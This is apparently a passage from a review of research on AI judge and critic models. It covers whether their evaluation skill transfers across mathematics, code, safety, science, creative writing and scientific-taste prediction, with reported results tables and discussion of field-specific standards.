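| Mathematics and code | 94.0% | 93.4% | 68.0% |
| All three | 92.6% | 93.8% | 82.2% |

Training the judge on mathematics alone raised its accuracy on code by 4.8 points, most of its eventual gain on code, but lowered its accuracy on safety by 3 points. Adding code to the training didn't help with safety either. These results come from one model on one test, but checking a proof plausibly has more in common with checking a program than either has with deciding whether to answer a dangerous question.

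A formula in the paper helps explain how a domain can suffer from training that never touches it. Let $g_d$ be the gradient for domain $d$, the direction in parameter space in which the judge's training loss there rises fastest. Training moves the other way. If the judge trains only on $d$, a small step of size $\eta$ changes its loss on another domain $e$ by roughly

$$\Delta L_e \approx -\eta\,\langle g_e, g_d\rangle.$$

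When the inner product $\langle g_e, g_d\rangle$ is positive, the two domains require similar changes to the model, so training on one improves the other. When it is negative, training on one makes the other worse.

To reduce this interference, Su and colleagues trained a separate specialist judge for each domain, then trained one general judge to match the appropriate specialist's word-by-word predictions. They tested the general judge on conversation and writing, which none of the specialists had trained on. It scored 61.0% on ordinary chat comparisons, compared with 59.4% before training and 58.1% for a judge trained on all three domains together. The chat test has only 129 requests, so these differences are weak evidence. The general judge beat the jointly trained one by 5.3 points at picking the best of several pieces of creative writing, but lost to it by 2.8 points when comparing two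 at a time.

CriticGPT's success outside code is the most encouraging example of a critic handling new kinds of work, though there is no comparison with ordinary ChatGPT.

### Exchanging critiques between mathematics and science

Another question is whether the critiques themselves are useful in another field when no judge is trained on them. In *CritICL*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) collected wrong answers from small models and had GPT-4o-mini label the type of mistake and write a critique. They then prompted a much larger model from the same family with each new question and up to five critiqued answers, chosen to illustrate mistakes the model was likely to make.

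The researchers built one collection from mathematics problems and another from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and tested each on both subjects. The first row of the table shows the results with five correct worked examples in the prompt.

| What the prompt contained | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Correct worked examples | 56.3% | 68.6% |
| Critiques of mathematics answers | 59.7% | 72.6% |
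| Critiques of science answers | 58.4% | 74.4% |
| Critiques from both | 59.5% | 74.1% |

In both directions, judges trained on critiques from the other subject improved roughly two-thirds as much as judges trained on the subject's own critiques. Judges trained on a mixed collection did almost as well as those trained on a specialised one.

In a separate comparison on four mathematics tests, critiques were hardly better than well-chosen correct examples unless they addressed mistakes the model was likely to make. The model averaged 57.4% with correct examples retrieved to suit the question, 57.7% with critiques that weren't matched to its likely mistakes, and 59.9% with critiques that were.

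No model's parameters changed in these experiments, and the scores measure how well the model solved problems, not how well it judged solutions. GPT-4o-mini is also a weak substitute for an expert. Still, the results show that advice about mistakes can be useful in a related subject, which makes it more plausible that a trained judge's knowledge could also carry over. However, mathematics and graduate science are more closely related than, say, mathematics and fiction.

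### Work by stronger or different models

A judge will usually be used on newer models than the ones whose work it learned from, so it needs to recognise the newer models' faults. *CritICL* gives some reason to think it can do this within a model family. Wu, He and colleagues ranked types of mistake by how often each model made them. The ranking for three small Qwen models combined was very similar to that of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model (a correlation of 0.91), and the correlation for Llama models was 0.88. Between the two families, the correlations were only 0.46 and 0.43.

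Critiques of another model family's mistakes still helped. With critiques of Llama's mistakes, the large Qwen model averaged 70.3% on three mathematics tests, compared with 68.8% with ordinary worked examples and 71.6% with critiques of Qwen's mistakes. A little over half of the benefit carried over, though these differences are small. The large Llama model showed a similar pattern.

Earlier results on judging work from new models are also mixed. Apple's sketch-trained reward model and Caddie's small critics helped some newer or larger models, but Ye and Benton's first-round judge failed as a single model's writing changed. Training a model against a judge can move its work away from what the judge knows faster than switching to a different model would.

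EnGRICH's critiques also helped two other models, Qwen3-32B and Ministral3-14B, improve their answers in mathematics, code and open-ended requests more than critiques from the other methods did. In that test, however, the judge picked the two best of eight candidate answers before advising on the revision, so some of the improvement must come from that selection.

None of these studies trained a judge on expert critiques of weak models' work and then compared its verdicts with experts' on much stronger work. This is a serious omission because obvious faults become rarer as models improve. The remaining judgments may resemble comparisons between two decent published apps, on which UIClip did little better than chance.

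### Scientific taste

Research proposals are a demanding case because it may take years to learn whether an idea was good. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations instead of expert critiques. They assembled about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, and trained judges to predict from titles and abstracts which paper in each pair had more citations. The training papers were from 2024 or earlier, and one test used papers from 2025.

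| Judge | Papers up to 2024: before training | After | 2025 papers: before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58.1% | 77.3% | 64.7% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 69.7% | 82.7% | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2% | 76.6% | 47.1% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 63.5% | 81.5% | 59.3% | 73.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 46.3% | 57.9% | 45.5% | 58.7% |

A judge gets credit for a pair only if it picks the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Some of the improvement, particularly in weaker models, may come from learning to pick the same paper regardless of order.

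The training clearly helped with later papers, which is a kind of transfer to new subject matter. Both Qwen3 judges did at least as well on them as on the older papers, while the two Qwen2.5 judges in the table lost more than 7 points. The Qwen3 models are newer and may contain more information about the topics popular in 2025. Tong and colleagues also report transfer to unseen fields and to other measures of how a community receives a paper.

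Whether this is taste is debatable. In one of the paper's examples, the judge correctly favours a paper on an optimisation algorithm over one on synthetic training data, partly because algorithms have more lasting appeal. That is a sensible prediction about citations, but a researcher could make the same prediction while thinking the second paper is better. Papers can be cited for their popular topics as well as their good ideas, and the labels don't separate the two.

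*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) argues for training models on records of where papers were published. It reports that leading models given explicit evaluation criteria performed near chance and placed too much work in the middle or favourable categories. On this view, a field's past decisions contain a standard that models can learn without anyone writing it down. This challenges the case for training on critiques, but journals' decisions also reflect fashion and hierarchy, and a model trained on them would learn those too.

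Individual researchers also want different things from the same proposal. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, score each proposal on six shared criteria, including novelty, generality and depth, then learn how much each researcher cares about them. If $x$ lists the differences between two proposals' scores and $w_u$ lists researcher $u$'s weights, the model predicts the preference from

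$$U_u = w_u^{\top}x + \text{adjustments for special cases}.$$

Suppose proposal A scores 2 points higher than proposal B on novelty and 2 points lower on generality. Even if two researchers agree about each proposal's strengths, one who gives novelty a weight of 0.6 and generality 0.3 prefers A by 0.6 points, and one who swaps those weights prefers B by the same amount.

The system starts with weights that reflect the research community's overall preferences, then adapts them to each researcher. To improve the shared part, a second model receives information about what happened after the proposal, such as later results and citations, and uses it to revise the scoring instructions. For example, if proposals got high novelty scores for claims they hadn't supported, it might revise the instructions to require more evidence. The judge never receives the later information.

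Seven quantum-algorithm researchers made 15 comparisons each. Fan and colleagues report that this was enough to capture sharply different tastes, including opposite choices on the same pair, and that changing the weights alone missed some of these conflicts. With so few researchers, the experiment is best seen as a demonstration that a general judge can be used where experts disagree about priorities, with only a few comparisons from each.

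### From judging to making

There is more evidence for transfer to new domains than for the other kinds of transfer, partly because it is easier to measure. Much of this evidence comes from models trained directly on critiques, as in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, but some comes from judges that supervise another model.

Li and colleagues used each of their Gemma judges to train a 4-billion-parameter model for 100 steps. On IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow precise instructions, the model rose from 84.8% to 87.1% with the EnGRICH judge but fell to 83.7% with the judge trained on outcomes. On creative writing, where another AI model decided which answers were better, it rose from 15.2% to 21.4% with the EnGRICH judge and to 19.2% with the outcome judge. The RC-GRPO and RM-NLHF judges were about as useful as the outcome judge. The training requests came from HelpSteer3, so the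 judges supervised the model in a familiar domain.

Tong and colleagues used their citation judge to train a second model to propose research ideas. The judge compared each idea with the others written for the same paper, and the model was rewarded according to how many comparisons the idea won. The trained model's ideas had higher predicted impact than the original model's. Citations can't confirm that prediction until someone carries out the ideas and publishes the results, so for now the result shows only that the model learned to write proposals that look promising.

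### General faults and field-specific ones

Wu, He and colleagues suggest that wrong assumptions, missed constraints and skipped steps are common to many kinds of reasoning, while misapplied formulas and confused scientific concepts are specific to particular fields. This fits their exchange of critiques between mathematics and science, and the finding by Su and colleagues that training on mathematics helped with code, but Wu, He and colleagues didn't measure transfer separately for each type of mistake. A judge that has learned to check whether an answer meets every requirement of a request can do so in almost any domain.

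Other standards depend on knowledge that a general judge may not have. A judge has to know a word's ancient meaning to recognise that a modern one has been read into a classical text. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), on translations of the Greek physician Galen, adapts the MQM marking scheme by making the accuracy and consistency of technical terms one of two main categories. In code review, the judge may lack knowledge of a particular project, as CodeRabbit often did when developers rejected its advice.

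Standards that reverse from one field to another are more troublesome. A medical translation should usually stay close to the source, but doing so often spoils a translated joke. Explaining every step helps in a textbook and can ruin a short story. A judge that applies such a standard in the wrong field will be worse than one that never learned it, and it may be just as confident. The evaluators that gave higher scores to worse translations of social media posts seem to have had this problem.

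Written criteria can help with field-specific standards. When Su and colleagues gave their specialist judges criteria for each domain, the general judge that learned from those judges improved by 1.7 points on average. The gain was largest in safety, the domain that had benefited least from training on the others. The general judge's assessments also became about a quarter longer, so more thorough checking may explain some of the gain. The near-chance results in the social sciences suggest that criteria help much less when they are hard to apply, since two reviewers can agree that a paper should be original but disagree about whether it is.

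Adapting a judge to a new field may not take many new examples. Zouhar and colleagues got most of the available improvement from 1,000 medical judgments, and Fan and colleagues adjusted a shared set of criteria to each researcher with only 15 comparisons. A team starting in a new field could reasonably begin with a judge trained on critiques from several fields, collect a small set of expert critiques where the judge disagrees with local experts, and hold back some of the experts' verdicts to test whether the judge has improved.
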